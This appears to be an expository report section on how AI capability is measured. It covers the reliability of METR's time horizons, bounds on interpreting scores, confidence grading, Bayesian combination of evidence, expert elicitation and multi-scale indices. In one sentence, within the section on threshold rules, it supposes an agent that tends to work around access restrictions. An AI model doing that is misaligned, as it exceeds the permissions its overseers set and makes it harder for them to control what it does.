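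To locate h, METR needs tasks that the best models fail, and during 2026 it began to run out of them. It estimated a horizon of about 12 hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours. In *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee 2026), METR's Joel Becker explained that adding or removing a single task could have changed an estimate of 14.5 hours to 8 or 20. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra 2026), written from inside METR, also attributes the noise to the test suite having few very long tasks and to METR more often guessing how long those tasks take humans. The estimates also became more sensitive to the analysis. *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (METR 2026) reports that correcting a modelling mistake lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20 percent but changed earlier models' horizons less.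 In May METR added a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

METR released a new version in November, with a suite of much longer and more open-ended tasks. The full title of *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". The paper's appendices cover the estimation of task difficulty, diagnostics for the time horizon and a modelling method called MCI. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra now finish tasks that take people about a work week, and that this length doubles about every 3.6 months.

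The same update included work that depends on judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR had models design new AI evaluations and that its staff considered none of the evaluations useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

Better models make both problems worse. Tasks that challenge them have to be longer, so the human comparison costs more. Lee calculates that paying one person to attempt a 160-hour task would cost at least $8,000, and METR would have to find an experienced programmer willing to spend a month on it. People are also more likely to disagree about whether the result of a long task is good, so fewer long tasks have an answer that a computer can check.

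### Four kinds of interpretive bound

A **scope** bound restricts a number to certain tasks, systems or conditions. METR's older suite consists mainly of self-contained software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity tasks with clear criteria for success. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* reviews the differences from real work that METR itself acknowledged, including that no task involves other agents and few penalize mistakes. METR also likens its human times to those of a new hire or freelancer, because an employee who knows the project would be faster. In follow-up work, METR found that agents did substantially worse when it judged their work as a whole rather than by automatic tests alone.

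People often apply a result beyond its scope without noticing, because the same word covers two things. Reynolds (2026), in *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose*, follows a typical argument from a base model's test score to a product built on the model, then to work that a person has reviewed, and finally to the consequences for clients. The argument may lack support even if there is good evidence for each step, because the studies may concern different systems or cases. For example, vendors advertised that the design of their legal research tools eliminated hallucinations, but a later evaluation found hallucinations on more than 17 percent of queries. Reynolds would mark each extension of a result as supported, defeated or unresolved, and opposes merging these verdicts into a score because that would bring back the aggregation problem.

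Scope bounds could become more precise. In September 2026, the research institute Ai2 released a method, described in *BenchMIRT*, for identifying which capabilities each benchmark question measures.

A bound on the **direction of bias** is a judgment that a number is probably too high or too low for a stated purpose. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October its agents completed 46 percent of internal research tasks that take a person two to four hours, up from 23 percent in March, and 35 percent of those that take four to eight hours. In METR's tests, the best models have a time horizon of around a work week, more than ten times as long as the two-to-four-hour tasks. The tasks, agents and definitions of success all differ, so nobody should use the gap as a correction factor, but it suggests that the time horizon overstates what agents do in real research. Naam's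 *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* draws this conclusion from data on use inside OpenAI and Google, and argues that the gap between forecasts and real work is growing.

The index can also understate capability. *Frontier Lag* cites findings that models often fail a task without tools and succeed with a better setup, in which case the failed test gives only a lower limit on capability. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that including human testers' failed attempts raises the horizons by 28 to 47 percent, because METR had averaged only the successful ones. This reanalysis doesn't contradict OpenAI's data, because it concerns the measurement on METR's own tasks, while OpenAI's data concern real work. An assessor therefore has to say which claim the bound applies to.

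Evidence that adds uncertainty without favouring a direction widens the interval. ErnestScribbler's confidence intervals for the horizons became 14 percent wider after the analysis included uncertainty in the human times. A systematic error as large as the usual difference between two people would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version, so the trend seems more secure than any single point on it. METR's range for Anthropic's rate of progress was also wider than the range from a benchmark index. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports 1.3 to 3 times the earlier rate from METR and 1.5 to 2.8 times from the index.

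Even a secure trend permits different forecasts. *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* found that four growth curves fit METR's data about equally well. Under one curve, models reach a horizon of 125 years between June 2031 and October 2033, and under another between July 2028 and March 2032. It also found that METR's 80% horizons were about ten times too long, because METR hadn't modelled how much tasks of the same length vary in difficulty.

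Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, used data from 228 tasks and 26 AI systems to re-estimate how a task's difficulty for AI depends on how long it takes humans. Difficulty hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes but climbs steadily at shorter and longer times. Going from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Fithian recommends publishing diagnostic plots with the horizons, which would let readers see where equal ratios do not represent equal progress.

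A **veto** rules out a conclusion whatever the number is. METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, so a long time horizon does not show that the models they tested can take over designing evaluations. Leaked test questions can likewise rule out using a score as evidence of skill. Vetoes are the easiest kind of bound to abuse, because a company could veto any result it dislikes. They are safest when the assessor has stated in advance which evidence would block which conclusion.

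### Confidence grades in other fields

Other fields have long published numbers with a judgement about how far to trust them. In 1990 the philosophers of science Silvio Funtowicz and Jerome Ravetz proposed a notation called NUSAP for scientific figures used in policy. The letters stand for numeral, unit, spread, assessment and pedigree. Pedigree concerns how people produced the number. Reviewers typically score it from 0 to 4 on criteria such as how closely the measured quantity matches the one of interest, how much data there is, how sound the method is and whether anyone has validated the result.

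A time horizon could score well on method and poorly on how closely it matches office work. Users of NUSAP sometimes average the pedigree scores into one figure for strength. That brings back the problem of averaging ordinal ratings and could hide the poor match, so an assessor would do better to report the scores separately.

Medical reviewers use GRADE, which sorts evidence about a treatment's effect into high, moderate, low or very low certainty. Randomised trials start at high and observational studies at low. Reviewers lower the grade for risk of bias, inconsistent results, indirectness, imprecision and signs that researchers left unfavourable studies unpublished. They can raise it for reasons such as a very large effect. The grade does not change the estimate, so a review may report that a drug cuts deaths by 20 percent and attach low certainty to that figure. Indirectness resembles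 a scope bound because it covers trials whose patients or outcomes differ from the ones a doctor cares about.

GRADE-CERQual applies the same four levels to findings from qualitative research. Reviewers start with high confidence in a finding and lower it if the studies had flawed methods, the data don't fit the finding well, there are too few data, or the setting differs from the one in question. AI assessors could use it to grade their confidence in the limit that qualitative evidence places on a score. A complaint that came up independently in interviews at several companies would be a stronger reason to limit a score than the same complaint from three colleagues.

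The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) uses two scales. Its likelihood terms refer to probabilities, with "likely" meaning at least 66 percent and "very likely" at least 90 percent. Its confidence terms, from very low to very high, summarise the quality of the evidence and how far it agrees, and the IPCC instructs its authors not to treat them as probabilities. Its 2021 report gives a very likely range of 2 to 5 degrees Celsius for how much the climate would eventually warm if carbon dioxide doubled, with high confidence in the lower end and medium confidence in the upper one. A single confidence grade for the whole range would have hidden that difference. AI assessors may also need separate grades, because tests often provide stronger evidence for a model's minimum capability than for its maximum.

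American intelligence analysts follow Intelligence Community Directive 203 (ICD 203), which also separates likelihood from confidence. In its 2015 version, "likely" means a probability of 55 to 80 percent. To avoid confusion, the directive forbids analysts to put a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence, whereas the IPCC often prints them side by side. Neither practice guarantees that readers will understand "likely" as it is defined.

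In all these systems, a reader who sees a score of 0.80 marked as low confidence can't tell whether the right figure might be 0.75 or 0.30. If the index is a weighted mean, an assessor can work out how far off the score might be.

### What leaving an indicator out assumes

Let R be the weighted mean of the indicators that the assessor keeps, after rescaling their weights to add up to 1. Let w be the original weight of the omitted indicator and u its unknown value. The full index would have been

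I = (1 − w)R + wu.

Subtracting R gives I − R = w(u − R), which is zero only if u = R or w = 0. Dropping an indicator and rescaling the weights therefore gives the same result as assuming that the indicator matches the average of the rest. An assessor who leaves out the evidence on loosely specified work gets the same index as by assuming that the model does equally well there, even if the assessor thinks of the omission as taking no position.

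The same is true of the ECI. If a model hasn't taken a benchmark, its capability estimate is the same as if it had taken the benchmark and scored exactly what the formula predicts.

In the running example, R is 0.80 and w is 0.3. If u can be anything from 0 to 1, the index lies between 0.7 × 0.80 = 0.56 and 0.56 + 0.3 = 0.86. The interviews narrow this range. If the index represents usefulness, and users find the model less useful than a score of 0.80 suggests, then the index, 0.56 + 0.3u, can be at most 0.80 rather than 0.86. This means u is also at most 0.80.

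| What the assessor assumes about u | Resulting index |
|---|---|
| It equals the test score (the effect of leaving it out) | 0.80 |
| It lies anywhere from 0 to 1 | 0.56 to 0.86 |
| It is no higher than 0.80, from the interviews | 0.56 to 0.80 |
| It is 0.25, from panel level 2 and equally spaced levels | 0.635 |

The economist Charles Manski developed this way of reasoning, called partial identification. Suppose 70 percent of the people in a survey answer a yes-or-no question, and 80 percent of those say yes. If nobody knows anything about the other 30 percent, the share of everyone surveyed who would say yes is between 56 and 86 percent. Researchers usually get a single figure by assuming that the people who didn't answer resemble those who did. Manski advises them to report first what follows from the data alone, then add assumptions one at a time so that readers can see what each contributes.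 Stronger assumptions give more precise conclusions that fewer people have reason to believe, a trade-off he calls the law of decreasing credibility.

More test questions would make R more precise, but they would leave the interval almost as wide, because its width comes from the missing indicator. Only evidence about loosely specified work can narrow it much. The interviews narrow it, and nobody has to turn them into a score. If the users turn out to have prompted the model badly, the assessor can withdraw that one assumption and return to the interval from 0.56 to 0.86.

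The comparison with the survey is imperfect because the assessor chooses the weight of 0.3, whereas the survey's 30 percent nonresponse rate is observed. If reasonable people would set the weight anywhere from 0.2 to 0.4, the interval that uses the interviews extends from 0.48 to 0.80. An assessor who wants to know the effect of an omission therefore still has to judge how much weight the omitted part deserves, though a range is enough.

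Intervals can also leave a ranking undecided. The second hypothetical model scored 0.60 on the tests, and the panel put it one level above the first. If loosely specified work has a weight of 0.3, the first model leads unless the second one's value for that work is more than 0.47 higher. The assessor knows from the panel's order that the second model is better at such work but not by how much, so they can't say which is better overall. Adding up the ratings would produce a winner, but only by assuming a distance between levels 2 and 3.

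### Whether readers remember the bound

Critics reply, with good evidence, that readers forget the caveats attached to a number. METR's chart spread from AI researchers to Wall Street investors, according to The Indian Express' *How do you measure an AI boom?*. When METR published its figure for Anthropic's Claude Mythos in May 2026, Marcus complained in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that alarmed readers had overlooked that the figure referred to 50 percent success on software tasks. Academics also omit qualifiers. *Frontier Lag* estimates that 52.5 percent of abstracts in its sample of AI evaluations draw conclusions about "AI" in general rather than the models tested. Among papers on reasoning models, 21.2 percent of the full texts disclose whether the researchers had switched reasoning on, but only 2.2 percent of the abstracts do.

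This is a strong objection to caveats in prose, but an assessor can build a bound into the published figure. A chart can show 0.56 to 0.80 as a bar with no dot in the middle. A label can read "well-specified software tasks, 50 percent success" instead of "capability". The assessor can also withhold a number that the evidence doesn't support, which prevents anyone from quoting it without its caveat. Epoch AI does this when a model has fewer than four benchmark results. For most of its field-specific indexes, it requires scores between 5 and 95 percent on at least two relevant benchmarks. METR's notice about 16 hours was weaker than withholding the numbers, since the estimates above that limit stayed on the chart.

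Scoring the qualitative evidence doesn't solve the problem either. Readers who forget that 0.80 refers to well-specified tasks will also forget that 0.635 depends on a weight of 0.3 and on equally spaced panel levels. Someone who later finds 0.80 without its explanation can rerun the tests to learn what it meant. But 0.635 on its own would mislead less in this case, because it reflects the panel's low opinion. An assessor who knows that readers will see only one figure and will use it to judge real work has a fair reason to prefer the mixed index.

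An interval is also less helpful for making a decision. Suppose a company will use the model only if its usefulness is at least 0.70. The range from 0.56 to 0.80 includes values above and below that threshold, and partial identification gives no reason to think the upper part is more or less probable than the lower. The company could gather more evidence on loosely specified work, or plan for the worst case and reject the model. To say how likely the model is to reach 0.70, the company would need to assign probabilities within the range.

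## The case for combining all the evidence in a probability

Suppose a company wants to know whether the hypothetical model can finish a month-long project unaided. The test index, the panel's rating and the interviews are all relevant evidence. An assessor can combine them without putting them on a common scale by asking how far each one should raise or lower the probability that the model can finish the project.

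A weighted mean requires a way to convert between test scores and panel levels, and nobody knows how many test points an interview is worth. It is easier to judge whether users would complain more about a model that can finish such projects or about one that can't. *Explicit Bayesian Analysis for Process Tracing* (Fairfield and Charman, 2017) applies this reasoning to political case studies. Fairfield and Charman argue that the same logic applies to all types of evidence, because one can ask how probable any statement is, whether it comes from an interview, an archive or a measurement.

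Decision-makers can also use a probability directly. If a finished project is worth $100,000 to the company and a failed one costs $30,000, the project is worth attempting when the chance of success is above 30/130, or about 23 percent.

### Bayes' rule in odds form

The odds of a claim are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false. A probability of 20 percent corresponds to odds of 0.2/0.8 = 0.25. Bayes' rule then takes a simple form:

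odds after the evidence = odds before × P(evidence if true) / P(evidence if false).

The fraction on the right is the likelihood ratio. It shows how many times more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. A ratio of 1 means the evidence doesn't bear on the claim.

Suppose the assessor starts at 20 percent and judges the ratios to be 3 for the test index and 1/2 each for the panel and the interviews.

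| Evidence | Likelihood ratio | Odds afterwards | Probability afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | – | 0.25 | 20% |
| Test index of 0.80 | 3 | 0.75 | 43% |
| Panel level 2 | 1/2 | 0.375 | 27% |
| Users' complaints | 1/2 | 0.1875 | 16% |

Taking the evidence in another order gives the same 16 percent. The three ratios multiply to 3/4, so the evidence as a whole counts slightly against the claim. A reader who started at 50 percent would end at 43, and one who started at 5 percent would end at about 4. If the assessor publishes the ratios, readers can apply them to their own starting probability.

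*From Narrative to Auditable Forecasts* (2026) uses the same formula for forecasts by AI agents, taking the starting probability from a quantitative model and adding one ratio for each further factor. The starting probability must not already reflect the evidence. If the assessor chose 20 percent after seeing the test scores, multiplying by 3 counts the scores twice.

### How to judge a ratio for an interview or an incident

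Fairfield and Charman advise imagining that each hypothesis is true and asking how surprising the evidence would then be. The assessor might expect to see complaints like these for 30 percent of models that can finish month-long projects and for 60 percent of those that can't. The ratio is 0.3/0.6 = 1/2. It would be the same if both guesses were too high by the same factor, so the assessor only needs to estimate how likely the complaints are under one hypothesis relative to the other.

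When a source makes a statement, the evidence is that the source made it, not that the statement is true. A salesperson would probably praise the model whether or not it can do the work. If the probability of praise is, say, 0.9 when the model can do the work and 0.8 when it can't, the praise has a likelihood ratio of only about 1.1.

Incidents need the same care, because a failure becomes evidence only if someone reports it. Suppose no one has reported that the model abandoned a long job, and that a model able to finish month-long projects would have a 95 percent chance of this clean record. If poor logging gives a weaker model an 85 percent chance, the clean record has a likelihood ratio of 1.1. With thorough logging, the weaker model might have only a 20 percent chance, and the ratio would be almost 5.

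It is harder to say what to expect if the claim is false, because a model can fall short in many ways. Suppose the chance of a high test score is 0.6 for a model that can finish a month's work, 0.4 for one that can manage only a week's and 0.1 for one that can manage only a day's. Suppose also that, if the claim is false, there is a one-third chance that the model can manage a week's work and a two-thirds chance that it can manage only a day's. The chance of a high score if the claim is false is then (1/3 × 0.4) + (2/3 × 0.1) = 0.2, and dividing 0.6 by 0.2 gives the ratio of 3 in the table. But the ratio is 6 when a month's work is compared with a day's and only 1.5 when it is compared with a week's, so the tests do little to distinguish a model that can do a month's work from one that can do a week's.

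Fairfield and Charman therefore compare specific rival explanations. One case is a 2005 Chilean tax reform, in which the right-wing opposition accepted the end of a subsidy for the rich. Informants told Fairfield that the opposition had blocked the measure several times before. Fairfield and Charman judged this testimony 1,000 times more probable if a public appeal to equality had changed the opposition's mind than if Chile's consensual institutions had, since those institutions hadn't changed. They judged it only twice as probable under the equality explanation as under a third, that the opposition's core supporters now had less to lose.

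Some assessors choose a verbal grade first and convert it to a ratio using a fixed table. Shiller, Duffy and colleagues (2026) did this in *Initial results of the Digital Consciousness Model* to assess whether AI systems are conscious, which is a different question from capability but also involves mixed evidence. Their base ratios were 1.5 for weak support, 3 for moderate, 8 for strong and 50 for overwhelming. Evidence from 206 indicators lowered the probability that 2024 language models were conscious from one in six to 8 percent. The researchers don't endorse that figure, because it depends heavily on the starting probability. They have more confidence in the direction of the change and in the ranking of the systems they compared.

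### Dependence and double counting

The calculation that gave 16 percent treats the panel and the interviews as separate evidence. Suppose instead that the panel based its rating on conversations with the same users. The assessor should then ask how probable the complaints are given that the panel has already chosen level 2:

joint ratio = ratio for the panel × P(complaints if true, given level 2) / P(complaints if false, given level 2).

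If the panel's rating only repeats what the users said, then given that rating, the complaints are equally likely whether or not the claim is true, so the last fraction is 1 and the probability stays at 27 percent. If the rating and the interviews overlap only partly, a ratio of 0.7 for the interviews would give 21 percent. The company in the example would try the project at 27 percent but not at 21 or 16, so its decision depends on where the panel got its information.

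The error from double counting grows quickly with the number of items. Ten interviews with a likelihood ratio of 1/2 each multiply the odds by 1/1,024, which takes a claim from 20 percent to 0.02 percent. If all ten users were describing the same faulty software update, the interviews might count as only one, which would give 11 percent. Multiplying ratios can therefore produce near-certainty from one repeated complaint. A weighted mean can also count evidence twice, but it always stays between its lowest and highest inputs.

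Shiller and colleagues illustrate the mistake with Wittgenstein's example of a man who doubts a newspaper story and buys another copy of the paper to check it. They still assumed independence within their model to keep it manageable, and acknowledge that this may count some evidence twice. Fairfield and Charman avoided the problem in one part of the Chilean case by merging interviews with a former president and a finance ministry official into one item. The two had probably discussed the reform and agreed on an explanation.

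In *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, a report on a workshop of 22 experts, Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) conclude that nobody has a principled way to combine test results, incidents and expert estimates. Most current risk models assume that their quantities are independent, usually without justification. A model with ten quantities has 45 pairs that may be related, and estimating all of these relationships can add more uncertainty than it removes. With so little data, an assessor is probably better off grouping evidence by its origin and judging one ratio for each group.

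### Delphi and the IDEA protocol

One assessor's ratios may be idiosyncratic, so it helps to ask several experts. If they meet and talk, the most senior or confident person may dominate. The Delphi method, which Norman Dalkey and Olaf Helmer described in 1963, has experts answer separately, read an anonymous summary of the group's answers and revise their own. *Scalable Delphi* (2026) credits the method with the core principles of structured elicitation: repeated rounds, anonymous feedback and controlled interaction.

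The IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate) is a modified Delphi method. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) applies it to AI. Experts study the material, make a private estimate with written reasons, discuss their disagreements, and make a second private estimate. The organisers then combine the results. The experts don't have to reach a consensus or change their minds. For each quantity, they give a lowest and a highest plausible value, a best guess, and their confidence that the truth lies within the range. This reduces overconfidence but takes a lot of work. According to *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025), a single ransomware scenario required 50 sets of estimates from each expert.

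Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*, tried IDEA on Cybench, a benchmark of hacking exercises. They told cybersecurity experts that a criminal group had a 25 percent chance of successfully creating malware without AI. The experts then estimated the group's chance with the help of an AI model, given the hardest exercise the model could solve. They did this for five exercises, which had taken the fastest human teams from 7 minutes to five and a half hours. The estimates were 30 to 35 percent for the models of the time and 40 to 65 percent for a model that could solve the whole benchmark.

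Only seven experts answered every question, and they disagreed widely. The researchers excluded answers from two experts who had misread the question, which shows that an assessor has to word a claim precisely. For example, "finish a month-long project unaided" could mean that the model produces some result or that engineers accept the result without changes.

Discussion and pooling seem to improve estimates. Hemming, Walshe and colleagues (2018), in *Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol*, tested IDEA on questions about natural resources and found that pooled estimates almost always beat individual ones, and that estimates improved further after discussion. Some AI researchers have replaced the human panel with language models playing experts, which is much cheaper. Jackson and colleagues warn that this is circular, since the systems making the estimates resemble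 those being assessed.

### Cooke's classical model

Roger Cooke's classical model gives more weight to experts who do better on "seed" questions, whose answers the organisers know but the experts don't. For each question, an expert estimates the 5th percentile, median and 95th percentile of the true value. These three estimates divide the possible answers into four bins with probabilities of 5, 45, 45 and 5 percent. For an AI panel, a seed question might ask how many of last month's AI-written changes a company's engineers accepted.

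The calibration score measures how well the true answers fit the stated probabilities. With N questions, and with s_k as the share of true answers in bin k and p_k as the probability of that bin, the model computes

T = 2N × Σ s_k ln(s_k / p_k).

The score is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would get a T at least this large, which the model calculates from a chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom. If the true answers to ten questions fall 1, 4, 4 and 1 in the four bins, T is 0.89 and the score is 0.83. If they fall 3, 2, 2 and 3, the expert's ranges were too narrow, T is 15.0 and the score is 0.002.

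The information score measures how concentrated an expert's distributions are compared with an even spread over the plausible range. An expert's weight is proportional to the product of the calibration and information scores, and is zero if the calibration score is below a cut-off. In this example, even if the overconfident expert had twice the information score, the better-calibrated expert would get more than 200 times the weight.

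Many experts would do badly on such a test. Colson and Cooke, in *Expert elicitation using the classical model to validate experts*, found that fewer than a third of the individual experts in 33 studies from 2006 to 2015 were statistically accurate. To test whether the weights help, Colson and Cooke (2017), in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, calculated them from 80 percent of the seed questions and tried them on the rest. Performance weights beat equal weights on the product of the two scores in 26 of the 33 studies. Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2020), in *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting*, extended the comparison to 49 studies, and performance weights did better in 42 of them.

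The advantage of performance weights came from narrower distributions rather than better calibration. On new questions, their average calibration score was 0.43, lower than the 0.54 for equal weights. *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) criticises earlier comparisons for judging performance by Cooke's own score and for testing the weights on the same questions used to set them. Cross-validation solves only the second problem.

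Cooke and colleagues also compared the size of prediction errors, a measure that doesn't depend on Cooke's score. Errors from a plain average of the experts' medians were, by geometric mean, 65 percent larger than those from the median of the performance-weighted distribution and 46 percent larger than those from the median of the equally weighted one. Equal weighting therefore gave errors about 13 percent larger than performance weighting (1.65/1.46 = 1.13), so most of the improvement came from asking for whole distributions and averaging them, and much less came from the weights.

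Double counting can affect the seed questions too. *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model* (Calleo, 2026) shows that if many answers share a cause, one surprise can make a well-calibrated expert look bad on all of them. In three social-science studies, 18 to 21 seed questions carried about as much information as 11 to 13 independent ones. Seed questions about AI would often have this problem, because one better model can raise results on every benchmark at once.

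### Linear and log-odds pooling

The linear pool, which Cooke's model uses, is the weighted mean of the experts' probabilities, Σ w_i p_i, where the weights add up to 1. The log-odds pool takes the weighted mean of the experts' log-odds, log(p_i/(1 − p_i)), and converts the result back to a probability. This is equivalent to taking the weighted geometric mean of the odds.

Only the log-odds pool gives the same answer whether the assessor applies new evidence before or after pooling. Suppose two experts with equal weights give the claim 10 and 50 percent, and both then accept a test result with a likelihood ratio of 3. Their probabilities rise to 25 and 75 percent, and either pool gives 50 percent. If the assessor pools first and then applies the ratio, the log-odds pool goes from 25 to 50 percent, but the linear pool goes from 30 to 56 percent. The drawback of the log-odds pool is that a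 single expert who says 0 percent forces the result to 0, so the linear pool is safer when some experts may be badly overconfident.

Neither pool adds up separate evidence. Suppose two experts both start at 20 percent, and each runs an independent test with a likelihood ratio of 3. Each arrives at 43 percent, so either average is also 43 percent. But the two tests together have a ratio of 9, which gives 69 percent. Pooling therefore makes sense when the experts disagree about the same evidence, but when they hold different evidence, the assessor should multiply the ratios.

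### Dempster–Shafer belief functions

Some people reject the starting probability because it can depend on how the options are listed. An assessor who knows nothing about the model and divides belief evenly gives the claim a probability of 1/2 if the options are "can" and "can't", but 1/3 if they are a day's, a week's and a month's work. Arthur Dempster and Glenn Shafer developed an alternative in the 1960s and 1970s that lets the assessor leave belief uncommitted.

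The assessor distributes a total mass of 1 over sets of possibilities. Suppose that, based on the panel's rating, the assessor puts 0.6 on "can't" and 0.4 on the set "can or can't". The belief in a claim is the total mass on sets that imply it, and its plausibility is the total mass on sets that don't contradict it. The claim that the model can finish the project then has a belief of 0 and a plausibility of 0.4.

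Dempster's rule combines independent sources by multiplying their masses, discarding the products of contradictory conclusions and rescaling the rest to add up to 1. Suppose the tests assign 0.5 to "can" and leave 0.5 uncommitted, while the other evidence assigns 0.6 to "can't" and leaves 0.4 uncommitted. The contradictory product is 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3. Dividing the remaining products by 0.7 gives 0.29 to "can", 0.43 to "can't" and 0.29 to neither. The belief in "can" is therefore 0.29, and its plausibility is 0.57.

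Lotfi Zadeh objected to the way Dempster's rule discards conflict. Suppose one expert is 99 percent sure that the model's main weakness is poor planning and gives 1 percent to poor memory. Another is 99 percent sure that it is poor use of tools and also gives 1 percent to memory. Memory is the only option that neither expert rules out, so the rule gives it 100 percent, even though both experts thought it very unlikely.

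Defenders of Dempster's rule reply that the experts caused this by ruling options out completely, and that Bayes' rule also produces strange results from likelihoods of zero. If the assessor reduces each expert's masses by a tenth and leaves the difference uncommitted, the belief in memory falls to about 1 percent. But the answer then depends on how much the assessor discounts each expert, which is as much a judgement as the choice of a starting probability. Dempster's rule also requires independent sources, so double counting remains a problem.

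### Invented precision and hidden reasons

Critics say that nobody knows whether the ratio for a set of interviews is 1/2 or 1/3, so the assessor has made up the precision in a result of 16 percent. Fairfield and Charman largely agree that numbers can disguise ambiguity. Political scientists still dispute whether the exercise is worthwhile. *Updating Bayesian(s)* (Zaks, 2020) criticises it, and *Understanding Bayesianism* (Bennett, Charman and Fairfield, 2021) defends it.

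One reply is to use ranges. Suppose the ratio is between 2 and 4 for the tests, between 1/3 and 2/3 for the panel, and between 1/3 and 1 for the interviews, where 1 means the interviews add nothing to the panel. A starting probability of 20 percent then gives a result between 5 and 40 percent. If the starting probability could be anywhere from 10 to 30 percent, the range widens to between 2 and 53 percent.

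As Fairfield and Charman object, a range only moves the arbitrariness to its ends, but it can still settle a decision. A company that needs a 60 percent chance of success can turn the project down without knowing the exact ratios. The company with a threshold of 23 percent learns from the range that its evidence is too weak to decide, which it would not have learned from the single figure of 16 percent.

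A single probability also doesn't show the reasoning behind it. One assessor could reach 16 percent from strong tests and bad interviews, and another from no evidence beyond a low starting point. New evidence, such as the discovery that users had prompted the model badly, would affect the two estimates differently. Assessors can show their reasoning by publishing the starting probability, each ratio and the reasons for it. Critics can then see whether they disagree about the starting point, a source's honesty or the overlap between sources. Fairfield and Charman think the method is most useful for locating disagreements like these. But it takes a lot of space, and their analysis of the Chilean case alone was longer than the original article, which covered that case and three others.

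Assessors can also check probabilities against outcomes. A common measure is the Brier score, the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 16 percent scores 0.03 if the model fails and 0.71 if it succeeds. Jackson and colleagues point out that assessors can't check forecasts of the catastrophes in AI risk models this way, because those catastrophes haven't happened. Claims about capability are easier to test, since the company can give the model the project and wait a month.

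The outcome of one project is weak evidence about whether 16 or 27 percent was the better estimate. If an assessor gives 25 independent claims a 16 percent probability each, about four should turn out true if that figure is right, with a standard deviation of nearly two, and about seven if the right figure is 27 percent. Either probability could easily produce the same count, so it would take roughly a hundred claims to show whether the assessor had been counting the same evidence twice.

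## The case for separate scales and threshold rules instead of a total

A company may want to know only whether a model is good enough at each part of a job, or whether AI has crossed a particular threshold, such as the twofold acceleration of research that Anthropic uses. In such cases, an assessor can report each ability on its own scale and state in advance what follows from each result, without calculating a total or a probability.

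Separate scales and threshold rules make most sense when strengths don't offset weaknesses. A model that writes excellent code but can't tell when its instructions are incomplete will build the wrong thing, and writing better code won't fix that. A strength can also make a weakness worse. If an agent tends to work around access restrictions, more coding skill makes it more dangerous but still raises its weighted mean of coding and reliability.

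Threshold rules also need only the order of the levels, so assessors don't have to assume that the steps between levels are equal. A rule can use an interview finding without converting it to a number, as long as the assessor has described beforehand what kind of finding would count.

### People and models on one scale

The ECI formula implies that a more capable test-taker has a higher expected score on every benchmark. This isn't true when people are compared with models. Most people solve nearly all the abstract puzzles in benchmarks such as ARC-AGI but score about as well as guessing on specialist science questions, and many models show the opposite pattern. On GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice science test, skilled generalists score 22 percent, guessing gives 25 percent and the best model scores about 95 percent. Whatever capability value the formula gives people, it ranks them and these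 models in the wrong order on either the puzzles or the science questions.

In 2026 researchers rebuilt the index to score each test-taker on four abilities: fluid intelligence (abstract puzzles), scientific knowledge and reasoning, agentic capabilities (long tasks), and legacy question answering (older benchmarks). In late August the leading models scored above every group of people on scientific knowledge, below the expert groups on fluid intelligence, and about level with skilled generalists on agentic capabilities. The four-ability version also predicted held-out scores much better than a one-ability version.

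The choice of four is less certain. The available scores fill only 6 percent of the table of test-takers and benchmarks, so the researchers had to add assumptions, for example that an expert is at least as good as a generalist at everything. Even then, four of their ten runs placed the human groups differently. Their formula also lets a strong ability make up for a weak one within each benchmark. They tried a version in which a benchmark requires every ability at once, but the calculation did not converge. The misordering is visible in the raw scores, so it doesn't depend on any of this.

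### The OECD's nine scales

The OECD AI Capability Indicators, released in beta in June 2025, have nine separate scales and no total. Three of them concern perceiving and acting in the physical world: vision, the handling of objects, and the intelligence of robots. The other six cover language, creativity, problem solving, social interaction, critical thinking (together with metacognition, which means thinking about one's own thinking), and a combined scale for knowledge, learning and memory. Each has five levels, from problems that AI solved long ago to performance that matches every aspect of the human ability. The OECD says more than 50 experts worked on the indicators over five years.

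The experts rate AI at the highest level at which it performs reliably. The OECD's *Constructing a framework to measure AI capabilities* explains that formal tests taken by both people and AI would be ideal, but that many areas have none. In those areas, the experts use competitions, analyses of individual systems and their own judgement. They also judge whether existing tests are relevant, and they use no formula to weigh test results against judgement. Standard benchmarks often exist for the middle levels, but the experts had to estimate some of the higher levels without solid measurements.

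The ratings describe the best systems of November 2024. Four abilities are at level 3 (language; creativity; vision; and knowledge, learning and memory), and the other five are at level 2. Some of these ratings are clearly out of date. The experts kept language models at level 2 in problem solving because hallucinations made them too brittle, and they thought this was still true of the preview of OpenAI's o1. OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* describes how the company's models have since begun to produce groundbreaking results on open mathematical problems. The OECD had planned its first update for early 2026.

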